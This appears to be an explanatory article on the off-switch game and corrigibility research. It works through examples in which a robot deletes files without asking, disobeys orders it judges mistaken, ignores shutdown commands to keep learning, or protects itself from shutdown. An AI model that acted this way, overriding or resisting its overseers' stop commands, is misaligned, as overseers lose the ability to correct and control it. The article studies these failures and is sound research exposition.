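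A robot with real doubt can tolerate some human error. In the folder example, waiting is worth 4 more than acting, so the human could make a few mistakes before the robot did better without her. If the robot is certain, it has no room for her mistakes, whether or not its certainty is justified.

### Why the robot doesn't shut itself off

In the off-switch game the robot has no reason to seek shutdown either. Shutting itself off is worth zero, and waiting for a rational human to decide is never worth less than zero.

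The robot should ask even when it thinks its idea is probably bad. If the odds in the folder example are reversed, there is a 20% chance that deleting the folder is worth +10 and an 80% chance that the human needs it and deleting it is worth −20. Deleting is now worth −14 on average, so a robot deciding on its own would shut itself off and get zero. Waiting is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, because the human will refuse if she needs the folder and asking carries no penalty. Waiting is no better than shutting off only if the robot is certain that its action can do no good, in which case the two are equally good.

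The robot also has no reason to provoke the human into switching it off. The game gives no bonus for being shut down, and the robot would do worse by its own objective if it destroyed something the human values.

The robot also has a reason to keep the switch working. If the switch broke in the original folder example, the robot could no longer rely on the human to block a bad deletion, and its expected utility would fall from 8 to 4. If it could repair the switch, it would give up as much as 4 units of utility to do so. The basic game has no moves for provoking the human or repairing the switch, but both extensions follow from the same payoffs.

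The game has only one human, so it doesn't model an agent that obeys strangers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention adding a second human as a question for later work.

### What the game takes for granted

The game lasts one round, in which the robot proposes one action and gets one answer. The human's answer is the robot's only source of information, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider an important limitation. If the robot could learn about U in some other way, it might do better to disable the switch first, collect the information, and then decide for itself. An email robot, for instance, might mute its owner's phone and read through the folder before deciding.

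In the off-switch game, the human answers before the robot has acted, so refusing always leaves her with a payoff of zero, the same as if the robot had never proposed the action. A real shutdown command often arrives halfway through a job, after some of the damage has been done, as Summer Yue's did.

In the off-switch game, asking takes none of the human's time or attention. If the loss of time and attention from each question outweighed Δ, a robot that counted this loss would act without asking, or would shut itself off if acting looked worse. When Rob is 90% sure about the hotel, any loss above 0.5 would be enough. Neth notes that Rob's proposal could also change what Alice wants, which Good's theorem doesn't allow for.

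The largest assumption is probably that the robot already shares the human's goal, since Theorem 1 describes how such a robot would behave but doesn't explain how to build one. A robot whose real goal is a sorted inbox gets no benefit from learning that its plan is bad for the owner, and the theorem doesn't show that it would have any reason to leave the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that assistance games were "first and foremost" an analytical tool. He thought that designing a system as the solution to one would not then meaningfully reduce the risk of a catastrophe, because the available methods could not keep track of the right kinds of uncertainty. Neth adds that nothing in the transformer, the design behind current language models, obviously corresponds to a rule like maximising expected utility.

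Finally, the human knows what the action is worth to her and answers accordingly. She therefore has to understand the proposal, and the robot has to do what it proposed, which Nalisnick thinks may be hard to enforce. She also must never press the switch by mistake, and she has to know at least as much as the robot about what will happen. *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) identifies the second assumption in earlier theoretical work.

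## What if the human presses the switch by mistake?

If the human can make mistakes, the robot may do better by ignoring her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They consider it irresponsible to give a toddler a big red off switch. The car's task is clearly to drive safely to the school. Its driving could be faulty, but a toddler would struggle to understand how, and is more likely to press the button because it is big and red. If she does, it seems right for the car to drive on.

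They add that the argument wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability. The argument depends on how well the person can judge whether the car should stop, so the car needs to estimate both that and how well it is driving.

### A human who errs mostly over small things

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the human as noisily rational, which means that she sometimes chooses wrongly, but mostly when little is at stake. The chance that she lets the action go ahead is

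π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where U is the action's value to her and β measures how error-prone she is. As β approaches zero she becomes the rational human of the basic game, and as β grows her answer approaches a coin toss.

With β = 10, she allows an action worth +1 only 52% of the time, one worth +10 73% of the time, and one worth +50 more than 99% of the time. In the folder example, where the robot believes that deleting is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, she would refuse a good deletion 27% of the time and approve a bad one 12% of the time. Waiting for her answer is then worth about 5.4, down from 8 with a rational human but still more than the 4 the robot gets by deleting at once. If β is 20, her error rates rise to 38% and 27%, and waiting is worth only 3.9, so the robot deletes the folder without asking.

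### What the robot gains and loses by waiting

Theorem 2 of the paper gives the incentive to defer when the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution:

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

- μ is the mean of the robot's belief. Left to itself, the robot acts if μ is positive and shuts itself off if μ is negative.
- σ² is the variance of the belief (the square of its standard deviation), and measures the robot's doubt.
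- π′ is the slope of π, or how much likelier the human becomes to allow the action when it is worth slightly more. E[π′] is the average slope over the robot's belief.
- Pr(C) is the chance of a correction, meaning that the human overrides what the robot would have done alone.

The second term, |μ|Pr(C), is what the robot would lose if corrections came at random. The first term is what it gains because the human's corrections depend on U. If E[π′] is negative, meaning that on average the human is more likely to allow worse actions, the robot should never wait for her.

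For a noisily rational human, E[π′] equals E[π(1 − π)]/β. This expectation shrinks if she is very error-prone. It also shrinks if she is very predictable, because the robot learns little from someone who nearly always gives the same answer.

The theorem follows from a standard result, Stein's lemma, which holds for a normally distributed U and any smooth, well-behaved function f:

E[U·f(U)] = μE[f(U)] + σ²E[f′(U)]

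Setting f to π gives the expected utility of waiting, which is μE[π] + σ²E[π′]. Now subtract the value of the best alternative:

- If μ is zero or more, the best alternative is to act, which is worth μ. Then Δ = σ²E[π′] − μ(1 − E[π]), and 1 − E[π] is the chance that the human presses the switch.
- If μ is negative, the best alternative is to shut off, which is worth 0. Then Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|E[π], and E[π] is the chance that the human lets the action go ahead.

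In both cases the last factor is the chance of a correction, which proves the theorem. (The proof sketch in the preprint appears to assign the two cases the wrong way round, but the theorem itself is right.)

For a belief with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, the terms work out as follows:

| β | σ²E[π′] | \|μ\|Pr(C) | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (rational) | 0.704 | 0.309 | 0.396 |
| 1 | 0.562 | 0.352 | 0.210 |
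| 2 | 0.398 | 0.398 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.233 | 0.441 | −0.208 |

The break-even point at β = 2 is exact, and a simple argument shows why. Take any amount u, and compare the case where the action is worth +u with the case where it is worth −u. The robot thinks +u is likelier by a factor of e^(2μu/σ²). The human is likelier to press the switch at −u than at +u by a factor of e^(u/β). Waiting helps the robot when she presses at −u and hurts it when she presses at +u, so waiting pays if the human's factor is the larger one. Whatever u is, that happens when

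β < σ²/(2|μ|)

The same condition holds when μ is negative. If μ is zero, the robot gains by asking unless the human's answer is completely random.

The car's confidence therefore matters as much as the toddler's poor judgement. If the car's belief has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, it will ignore anyone whose β is above 0.2. It will even ignore an attentive adult with a β of 0.5, who makes the wrong choice less than once in 20,000 times when 5 units are at stake.

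### Any belief and any kind of error

A toddler who presses a button because it is red probably makes just as many mistakes when a lot is at stake, so the noisily rational human flatters her. Wängberg and colleagues drop both that assumption and the normal distribution. Their human picks the better option with some probability and otherwise picks the worse one, and the probability can differ between good and bad actions. Write

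- p₊ for the chance that she allows a good action, and
- p₋ for the chance that she blocks a bad one.

In terms of the upside and downside from the basic game, the expected utilities in their proof are:

- shut itself off: 0
- act: upside − downside
- wait: p₊ × upside − (1 − p₋) × downside

The robot waits for the human if waiting beats both acting and shutting off. Waiting beats acting if the harm she prevents outweighs the good she blocks, which means p₋ × downside is greater than (1 − p₊) × upside. Waiting beats shutting off if the good she allows outweighs the harm she lets through, which means p₊ × upside is greater than (1 − p₋) × downside.

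(These conditions come from the proof because the printed results contain slips. The main theorem has p₋ where it needs 1 − p₋, and the printed condition for preferring to act could never hold. The formulas also need a small repair if her reliability varies with the amount at stake. In that case p₊ and p₋ have to be averages that give more weight to larger stakes.)

The human can press the switch needlessly or fail to press it when she should, and which mistake matters more depends on what the robot would do on its own. If it would act, it still gains by waiting for a human who sometimes misses a bad action but never blocks a good one, since every press prevents some harm. It starts to ignore her only if she blocks good actions too often. If the robot would otherwise shut itself off, needless refusals leave it no worse off, because it wasn't going to act anyway, but it stops asking her if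 she approves too many bad actions.

Carey and Everitt reach a related conclusion about robots in assistance games generally. They list four conditions that together guarantee that the robot shuts down when it should. One is that the human never requests a shutdown when it isn't needed.

### One model, both failures

To see both effects in the folder example, suppose the human is right with the same probability p whether the deletion is good or bad. With the original belief of +10 at 0.8 and −20 at 0.2, the upside is 8 and the downside is 4. Waiting is worth

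8p − 4(1 − p) = 12p − 4

and deleting at once is worth 4. The robot waits if p is above 2/3. If p is lower, it deletes the folder and gives her no chance to object.

Now suppose the robot is less optimistic and believes +10 has probability 0.6 and −20 has probability 0.4. The upside is 6 and the downside is 8, so deleting at once is worth −2. Waiting is worth

6p − 8(1 − p) = 14p − 8

and shutting itself off is worth 0. If p is below 4/7, the robot shuts itself off unasked.

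| Chance that the human is right | Value of waiting, first belief | Robot's move | Value of waiting, second belief | Robot's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | Wait | 6 | Wait |
| 80% | 5.6 | Wait | 3.2 | Wait |
| 60% | 3.2 | Delete without asking | 0.4 | Wait |
| 50% | 2 | Delete without asking | −1 | Shut itself off |

The robot has the same goal and the same rule for choosing throughout, but in the bottom row it ignores the human's judgement under one belief and stops too readily under the other. In the second case, it stops even though it thinks there is a 60% chance that she would be glad to lose the folder, because it doesn't trust her to stop it if she wants to keep the folder.

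*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) reduces the game to a similar pair of probabilities, that the human is rational and that the action is better than switching off. If the possible gain and loss are equally large, the conditions above simplify to one rule, which is that the robot waits if it thinks the human is more likely than the robot to be right.

### What strict obedience costs

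A robot that always obeyed would avoid these calculations, but it would also carry out all of the human's mistakes. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, measure how much the human loses as a result. In their model, a human gives a robot a long series of orders, and the robot decides whether to follow each one. The human knows what she cares about, but the robot has to infer it from her orders. She is noisily rational, meaning that she is more likely to give better orders but sometimes makes mistakes.

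Suppose a human wants her newsletters archived, but one time in ten she slips and tells the robot to delete one. A strictly obedient robot deletes a tenth of her newsletters. A robot that has received nine orders to archive and then one to delete can infer that the last was probably a slip, and archive that newsletter too. This robot does better than the obedient one only because it disobeys the mistaken order.

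Milli and colleagues use the term "autonomy advantage" for how much better a robot does than one that always obeys. They prove that this advantage is never negative on average if the robot has a correct model of the human and acts on its best estimate of her preferences. Such a robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. As it learns more about her preferences, its advantage grows and it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are right. If the human makes more mistakes, the robot can eventually gain more by disobeying, but it also takes longer to learn what she wants.

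All of this assumes that the robot's model includes everything the human cares about. If the tenth newsletter is a scam and the model doesn't include scams, the robot will mistake her sensible order to delete it for a slip. When Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose models left out some relevant features, the robots were less obedient than they should have been and could do worse than a strictly obedient robot. Robots whose models included irrelevant features were more obedient than necessary, but still did better than a strictly obedient one. Designers who are unsure what matters to people should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

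In one of their small examples, a robot can choose among three actions, which score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on two features. Whatever weights the human gives the features, one of the outer actions is at least as good as the middle one. The middle action is therefore never the single best choice, so the robot never follows an order to take it. Milli and colleagues don't say what the actions are, but if the middle one is to do nothing, this robot will never obey an order to stop.

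One proposed safeguard is for a robot to obey strictly during a trial period, which lasted ten orders in the experiment that tested it. For each order, the robot checks whether it would have chosen the same action after learning from that order alone. If it would often have chosen differently, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. Robots whose models were missing features did better with this check than without it.

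Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a fault that the check can't detect. (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the mathematical version of assistance games.) Suppose a robot can't tell two actions apart, and the human always orders the better one. Because the robot treats both as the same action, it predicts her orders perfectly and passes the trial, but then takes the worse action every time. If the better action was to shut down, the robot will permanently ignore shutdown commands.

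Milli and colleagues think that robots should decide intelligently when to follow orders in the long term, but that until then designers should make sure robots "err on the side of obedience".

### Where the robot's doubt comes from

In the basic game, the robot starts with a belief about U. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, the robot learns its belief from the human's choices, which may include mistakes. In economics, a signalling game is one where a player who knows something sends a message to a player who doesn't. Here the message is a list of choices between pairs of options, such as risottos with different amounts of butter. The robot uses the list to estimate the human's tastes. It then thinks of a new recipe and decides whether to make it, drop it, or let her choose between it and her usual one.

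The human is boundedly rational, which means that she chooses as well as her limited time and abilities allow. If she likes two recipes about equally, her choice is close to a coin toss, but if one is much better she will almost certainly pick it. The paper proves four results:

| | Robot has no doubt about her tastes | Robot has some doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Human never errs | Waiting is at least as good as anything else | Waiting is always best |
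| Human sometimes errs | Waiting is never best | Waiting is best if the doubt is large enough compared with her errors |

These results match what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found, except that the robot's uncertainty now comes from data. The paper also reports 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned a person's tastes from 30 of her error-prone choices. Robots that kept only their single best estimate of her tastes, as an ordinary neural network would, never let her decide, while those that also tracked their uncertainty about it sometimes did.

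The first of these findings follows from the proof, because a robot with a single estimate has no doubt left, however little it has learned. It is still a useful warning, because a designer could train a robot on real human choices and accidentally produce one that never asks. The simulations made the robots' task easier in one respect, by drawing the human's tastes from the same range of possibilities that the robot assumed at the start. The paper concedes that this is unlikely in real applications.

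The paper also criticises Wängberg and colleagues for treating a human who errs as someone trying to minimise her own utility. That is an odd description of how people make mistakes, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic, because with only two options a mistake always means picking the worse one.

### Can a robot excuse any disobedience?

These results are worrying because the robot decides how competent the human is. If it deletes the folder without asking, it can always say that it thought she was right less than two-thirds of the time. An observer who sees only the deletion can't tell whether that estimate was fair.

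When the human disagrees with the robot, that can make the robot think she is more likely to be careless. Suppose the robot thinks she is equally likely to be careful, and right 95% of the time, or careless, and right 50% of the time. It is 80% sure that she would be glad to lose the folder. A careful human would then press the switch 23% of the time, and a careless one 50% of the time. When she presses it, the robot's estimate of the chance that she is careless rises from 50% to 68%. If it had been 99% sure about the folder, the estimate would have risen to 89%. The robot is reasoning correctly in both cases, but the surer it is of its plan, the more her objection raises its estimate that she is careless.

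The human can look unreliable even when she hasn't made a mistake. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* considers a human who must choose between options she can't rank. For example, she may not be able to say whether an old folder's sentimental value matters more than a tidy inbox. If the robot makes her choose, she might say "keep it" today and "delete it" tomorrow. This looks irrational to the robot, and so seems like a reason to trust her less.

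Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that realistic systems must allow for human error to perform well. They write that if a robot really knows what the human wants and thinks she may choose badly, it should take steps to prevent that. They are right within the model, because a robot that follows the conditions above leaves her better off on average, provided its beliefs are accurate.

The conditions don't let a robot ignore the human merely because she is usually wrong. In the earlier example, the owner's email agent did 10,000 jobs, and she sent 50 useful shutdown commands and 495 needless ones. The agent could truthfully say that 91% of her commands were mistakes. But obeying all of them would save her $50,000 and cost her $4,950, so it should obey. The agent would miscalculate only if its beliefs were wrong. If it thought its harmful plans were just over ten times rarer than they really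 are, the same reasoning would lead it to ignore every command.

People most need a last resort when the agent's beliefs are wrong. Carey points out that a shutdown button is for cases where every other assurance has failed, including when the system is already ignoring its operators. He concludes that unless designers get the robot's beliefs and reward function right, theorems about well-informed robots are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". He would prefer a small, carefully verified piece of code that can override everything else. The argument for letting a robot disobey is therefore much stronger for ordinary orders, such as what to do with a newsletter, than for the command to stop.

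The car doesn't need to judge the toddler's competence, because its maker or owner can decide in advance who has access to the switch, as with a child lock. Milli and colleagues describe a similar pair of cases, in which a car should let its owner take over when it is driving too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child accidentally turn on manual driving. A rule about who may give the command handles both cases, and it still works if the car wrongly thinks its owner is a poor judge of driving. The car would also have to obey its owner's mistaken commands, but if it stops by pulling over somewhere safe, most of these mistakes will only delay the owner.

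## How much doubt about its goal should an agent have?

The more doubt a robot has about the value of its action, the stronger its incentive to leave the off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that a completely uncertain robot would have the largest margin of safety but couldn't do anything useful for the human, because it would have no idea what she wants.

### Why extra doubt is free in the basic game

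This cost doesn't appear in the basic game. In the folder example, a rational human who gets to decide is 8 better off on average. If the designer makes the robot think that a good deletion and a bad one are equally likely, it still waits for her answer. A robot that is 99% sure also waits, because any real doubt is enough when the human is rational. Her average gain is 8 in both cases because she makes the decision, and she makes it perfectly whatever the robot believes.

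Extra doubt can cost her something only if the game has at least one of these additions:

- a human who makes mistakes,
- a price for asking her, or
- several actions, from which the robot has to choose one to propose.

Suppose a human is noisily rational, with β measuring how error-prone she is, and the evidence supports a belief about an action's value to her with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. Acting at once is worth 1. If β is 4, her errors make asking her first worth only 0.79, so a robot with the right belief acts. If the designer had raised the robot's standard deviation to 3, it would ask anyway, and she would lose about 0.21. Too little doubt can do as much harm. If β is 1, asking is worth 1.21, but a robot with a standard deviation of only 1 would act without asking, and she would again lose about 0.21.

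### A designer and an unknown customer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study the trade-off by adding a designer to their model, who programs the robot before she knows which customer will get it. From market research, she knows how the action's value, U, varies among customers. She also knows that each customer will give the robot a hint, which is a noisy observation of U. She can make the robot more doubtful by programming it to treat hints as less reliable than they are.

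If both the customers' values and the errors in their hints follow normal distributions, the correct belief after a hint x has

mean = (ν²m + τ²x) / (τ² + ν²) and variance = τ²ν² / (τ² + ν²)

where m is the average value among customers, τ is the standard deviation of their values, and ν is the standard deviation of the errors. Exaggerating ν raises the variance, as the designer intended. It also pulls the mean away from the customer's hint and towards the market average.

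For example, suppose an email robot can propose either archiving a customer's newsletters or unsubscribing from them. The value customers place on each action has a standard deviation of 10, and the errors in their hints have a standard deviation of 5. The designer programs the robot to assume that the errors' standard deviation is 20.

| | Archive | Unsubscribe |
|---|---|---|
| Average value among customers | 4 | 0 |
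| This customer's hint | 0 | 8 |
| Robot's estimate with the true error of 5 | 0.8 | 6.4 |
| Robot's estimate with the exaggerated error of 20 | 3.2 | 1.6 |

The doubtful robot proposes archiving because most customers like it, although this customer has hinted that she would rather unsubscribe. She can reject archiving, but she can't approve unsubscribing because the robot never proposes it. Even if she never makes a mistake, she gets about 2.2 on average, compared with about 6.6 if the robot had proposed unsubscribing.

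Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied the robot's doubt, measured as the standard deviation of its belief. The robot's incentive to defer, Δ, rose with its doubt. Its value to the customer rose at first, peaked where its doubt matched that of the correct belief, and then fell. The peak's location generalizes beyond their example. For each hint, a robot with the correct belief picks the move that is best on average for the customers who would give that hint, so no other belief can do better.

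If a robot starts out overconfident about its goal, giving it more doubt makes it both easier to switch off and more useful, until its doubt matches the evidence. The results have been taken as evidence that building systems that allow themselves to be turned off is likely to make those systems less valuable, but this is true only past that point.

They also varied the number of actions the robot could choose from. With more actions, the designer had to give up more value to reach the same Δ. One likely reason is that exaggerated doubt can mislead the robot about which action to propose, as it did with the newsletters. Another is that the best of many options usually looks very good, which weakens the incentive to ask. If the best action's estimated value rises from 1 to 3, for example, the designer has to raise the standard deviation from 2 to about 3.6 to keep Δ the same. Hadfield-Menell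 and colleagues expect that encouraging oversight will get harder as AI systems make more complex decisions.

They advise designers to represent the agent's uncertainty about each action accurately, because an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. The agent should be calibrated, meaning its probabilities match how often its actions turn out to be good. If it is 80% sure that each of a hundred actions is good, about eighty of them should be.

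### What miscalibration costs

Suppose an agent's actions are worth +1 when they are good and −10 when they are bad, and the agent can't tell which are which. It can ask a human who always answers correctly, but each question takes up time and attention worth 0.3. If p is the probability that an action is good, the agent's options are worth:

- act: p − 10(1 − p)
- ask: p − 0.3
- shut itself off: 0

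Asking is better than acting if p is below 97%, and better than shutting off if p is above 30%. The agent chooses based on its estimate of p, but the human's payoff depends on how many of the actions are actually good.

| Agent's belief that an action is good | What the agent does | Average payoff if 98% are good | Average payoff if 80% are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | Acts | 0.78 | −1.2 |
| 80% | Asks | 0.68 | 0.5 |
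| 20% | Shuts itself off | 0 | 0 |

If 98% of the actions are good but the agent believes only 80% are, it always asks, and the human gets 0.68 per action when she could have had 0.78. If 80% are good but the agent believes 98% are, it always acts, and she gets −1.2 per action when she could have had 0.5. She loses 1.7 per action when the agent is overconfident, seventeen times the 0.1 she loses when it is underconfident.

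The size of that gap depends on the stakes chosen. If a bad action were worth −2 instead of −10, both agents would behave as before, but underconfidence would lose 0.26 per action and overconfidence only 0.10. The loss from an unnecessary question is limited to the penalty for asking, while an unnecessary risk can do as much harm as the worst thing the agent might do. Designers who can't get the agent's doubt exactly right should therefore prefer too much doubt if mistakes could be disastrous, but they have much less reason to if mistakes would do little harm. Too much doubt can also be harmful. The agent in the bottom row of the table stops too readily, since it shuts itself off without asking although most of its actions would be good.

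An agent deciding whether to ask should consider how much a mistake would matter as well as how unsure it is. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) considers language-model agents that can hand a decision to an expert. Such an agent should do so when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the loss from asking. For example, an email agent may not know whether its owner likes her newsletters sorted by date or by sender, but a wrong guess would hardly matter. It may be 99% sure that a folder is worthless, yet still need to ask because the folder could contain her only copy of a contract. Handing over early is more valuable when mistakes can't be undone. Asking the owner about something she doesn't know uses up her patience without reducing the agent's doubt.

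If an agent asks about everything, its questions can also stop working as warnings. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot about to grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is giving way. Going ahead would give the operator an expected payoff of −840, compared with +430 if the bracket were sound. The operator can't see the bracket and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. By her estimate, the grab is worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would allow it.

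Asking a question lowers the payoff by 100 in this example. If the operator knows that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she infers the hazard from the question and stops the grab. The robot doesn't know how much she cares about safety, but asking is worthwhile if it thinks there is more than about a 12% chance (100/840) that she would want it to stop. If the robot asked before every grab, she would learn nothing about the bracket from its question. She would then rely on her estimate of 49 and allow the grab, and the shelf would collapse.

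### Permission for every mug

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) examines the off-switch game when feedback takes effort to give. It describes a household robot that asks whether it should shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. The robot would probably never do anything its owner didn't want, but it would demand so much of her attention that it would be practically useless. If it asks at every step, the total effort required of her grows in proportion to the number of steps. The best robot for her will therefore sometimes act without asking, even though it has some doubt.

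Freedman and Gleave are unsure whether to call this household robot corrigible. In the off-switch game, acting without asking counts as bypassing the human, just as disabling the switch does. But the robot still values its owner's feedback, and they expect it to shut off if she tells it to.

The game combines asking permission with having a working off switch, but a designer can separate the two. Each request for permission takes the owner's time, while the switch takes none until she uses it. A robot could rinse plates without asking and still stop as soon as she called out. That would be enough for any job she can interrupt before it does much harm. Asking first is worth the owner's time mainly for actions that finish before she can react, such as permanently deleting a folder.

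### When there is work left to do tomorrow

When the game has one round, a robot that shuts down loses only the action it proposed. Freedman and Gleave extend the game to many rounds, where a robot that shuts down also loses every later chance to learn and act. In their version, the robot can do nothing for a round and stay switched on.

The example has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. The robot doesn't know these values. It proposes the bad action in the first round, and the human tells it to shut off. In the one-round game the robot would obey, because it would have learned that its only available action was bad. Here it has 99 rounds left and another action to propose. If it thinks the second action is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, staying on and asking about that action in the next round has an expected value of 0.5 × 99 = 49.5, compared with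 0 for shutting down. It therefore ignores the command.

The robot is still trying to serve the human's interests, and in this example it is right that she would be better off if it stayed on. The problem arises partly because she can't reject its proposal without also telling it to shut off. Freedman and Gleave fix this by letting her say "wait", which tells the robot to drop this action but stay on. A rational human will then choose "off" only if nothing else the robot could do is worthwhile, so the robot has no reason to resist.

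But the fix requires the human to judge everything the robot might do in the future, and Freedman and Gleave doubt that people can do this reliably. They expect human errors to increase as plans become longer and more complicated, and a robot that expects more errors will be more likely to disregard the command. They suggest asking the human to judge only small, simple steps, but then the robot has to ask far more often, which brings back the burden of giving feedback. A commenter on their post adds that small steps aren't always easy to judge. For instance, a person who had to approve individual bits sent over the internet would have no idea what they were for.

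Freedman and Gleave conclude that the theoretical result is fragile, because small, realistic changes to the game break it. They are less worried about how it breaks, since their disobedient robots typically pause or wait for more information and are unlikely to go ahead with the plan the human has just rejected. They suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. The pausing is reassuring only if the robot's beliefs are roughly accurate, because a robot that stays on against orders and misunderstands what people want may not remain idle for long. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* also treats a single exchange and leaves the repeated version to later work.

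### When there is nothing left to learn

A robot that keeps learning what the human wants will gradually lose its doubt and therefore its incentive to defer. If asking has any downside, the robot will stop asking before it is completely certain. Critics of assistance games call this the problem of fully updated deference, in which an agent that has learned all it can from people has no reason left to defer to them. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) regards it as a basic flaw in using doubt to make agents accept shutdown.

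If the robot has learned the right thing, this may be harmless, since it will do what the human wants anyway. Suppose instead that an email robot is certain its owner wants her mail sorted, and doubts only whether she wants it sorted by date, sender or topic. Sorting in the right order is worth 10 and in the wrong order 0. The robot starts sorting by date, and she sends a shutdown command. It rules out sorting by date and considers what to do next:

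- guess between sender and topic, worth 5 on average
- shut down and let her do the sorting, worth 7 because she knows the order but will get less of it done
- ignore the command, study her old folders until it knows the order, and then sort, worth 9 after subtracting 1 for the time this takes

If the robot had only the first two options, it would shut down, which is how the argument for assistance games is supposed to work. But the last option beats both, so the robot stays on, finds out that she prefers sorting by sender, and moves all her mail. She had sent the command because she needed her mail left where it was. The robot was unsure how she wanted it sorted, but never considered that she might not want it moved at all.

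Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the problem with a more extreme example, an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. People argue that it should let them take over because it isn't sure of the colour. Instead, it asks them the colour and then has no further use for them. The article also includes a short exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where much of the work on assistance games takes place.

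Yudkowsky argues that an agent will stop deferring, even while uncertain about its goal, once it expects that no further evidence will settle its remaining doubts. A comment in an online discussion, *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, similarly notes that uncertainty about a goal matters only while there is information left to gain. Yudkowsky adds that an agent can predict when it will stop deferring, so if it expects to know enough next month, it has a reason to protect itself from shutdown today.

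Russell replies that the agent in MIRI's example could end up certain of such a bad goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero at the start. A sensible designer would start the agent with broad, weak beliefs about the goal that give the true one some probability. The agent would then act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing as it gradually learned what people want.

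The difference between a tiny probability and zero matters. Suppose the email robot starts out thinking there is a one-in-a-million chance that its owner doesn't want her mail moved at all, and that each shutdown command is ten times more likely if she doesn't. After six commands, the robot will think the chance is about even. If it starts at zero, no number of commands will change its mind. Even a robot that starts with a small probability may learn very little if it blames her commands on carelessness, so its beliefs about her mistakes have to be reasonable too.

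Russell also questions whether staying on to learn gets around the off-switch game. Continuing to observe is itself an action, and the human may object to it, for example if the robot is blocking a railway line. A robot that isn't sure she will allow it should propose it and wait for her answer. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, Russell doesn't see the problem. The email robot would ask before reading the old folders if it thought she might mind. But it plans to sort her mail after reading them, and it would see no harm in sorting because it is certain she wants her mail sorted.

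Russell thinks a near miss could be good enough even if the agent's starting belief excludes people's exact goal. If it settles on a goal that gives them 99.9% of the value they could have, they will probably still do much better than they would on their own. Russell is measuring the miss by its result, whereas Yudkowsky expects that small mistakes in what the agent learns can have enormous results. He also expects that any learning rule people currently know how to write would lead the agent far from what they value. For example, a robot could be right about 999 of every 1,000 messages and still ruin its owner if the remaining one was her contract. Astral Codex Ten identifies the main disagreement as whether an agent could end up with a wrong idea of human values that nobody can correct. Neither man has an experiment that settles this, since nobody has built the kind of agent they are arguing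 about.

Russell and Yudkowsky agree that a good rule for learning human values would be far simpler than a full description of those values. Russell compares the rule to a method for computing square roots, which is much easier to write down than the square root of a trillion-digit number. But Yudkowsky says that finding the right rule would produce an agent that nobody needs to stop, which is different from an agent that people can stop. If the programmers had left out one line of code, the agent wouldn't let them put it back.

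The commenter in *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* doesn't find fully updated deference a very compelling objection to relying on uncertainty, but has other reasons for rejecting that approach when the AI is superintelligent.

A designer might try to keep the agent permanently in doubt, for instance by never letting it become more than 96% sure that an action is good. In the earlier example, where actions are worth +1 or −10 and each question reduces the payoff by 0.3, the agent would then keep asking forever. If 99.9% of its actions were in fact good, the human would get an average of about 0.70 per action when the agent asked and 0.99 when it acted without asking, so the questions would lose her about 0.29 per action. This permanent underconfidence is one reason to look for agents that accept shutdown however sure they are.

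## What else can lead a well-meaning agent to override the human?

The robot in the off-switch game wants whatever is good for the human, but it defers to her only under certain conditions. Besides her competence and the drawbacks of asking her, these conditions concern what each of them knows, whether the robot has a sound model of her goals, how it learns from her answers, and whether it is the only robot. When one of them fails, a robot that is trying to help may act without asking or carry on after a shutdown command, which sometimes leaves the human better off and is sometimes a mistake.

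### When the robot and the human know different things

In the basic game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes that assumption. "Partially observable" means each player may see only part of the situation.

In their File Deletion Game, a human wants a robot to delete some files. Her computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The robot obtains some code for the job. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0, and only the robot knows which. It can run the code, ask her whether to run it, or drop the idea. If the code runs, both players receive one of these payoffs:

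| Human's version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code on the newer system just fails to delete anything. If the code doesn't run, the payoff is 0.

Suppose the robot always asks. A human with version 1.0 faces a payoff of either +3 or −5, which averages −1, so she refuses. A human with version 2.0 faces either −1 or +5, which averages 2, so she approves. The code runs only when the human has version 2.0, and the average payoff over the four equally likely cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

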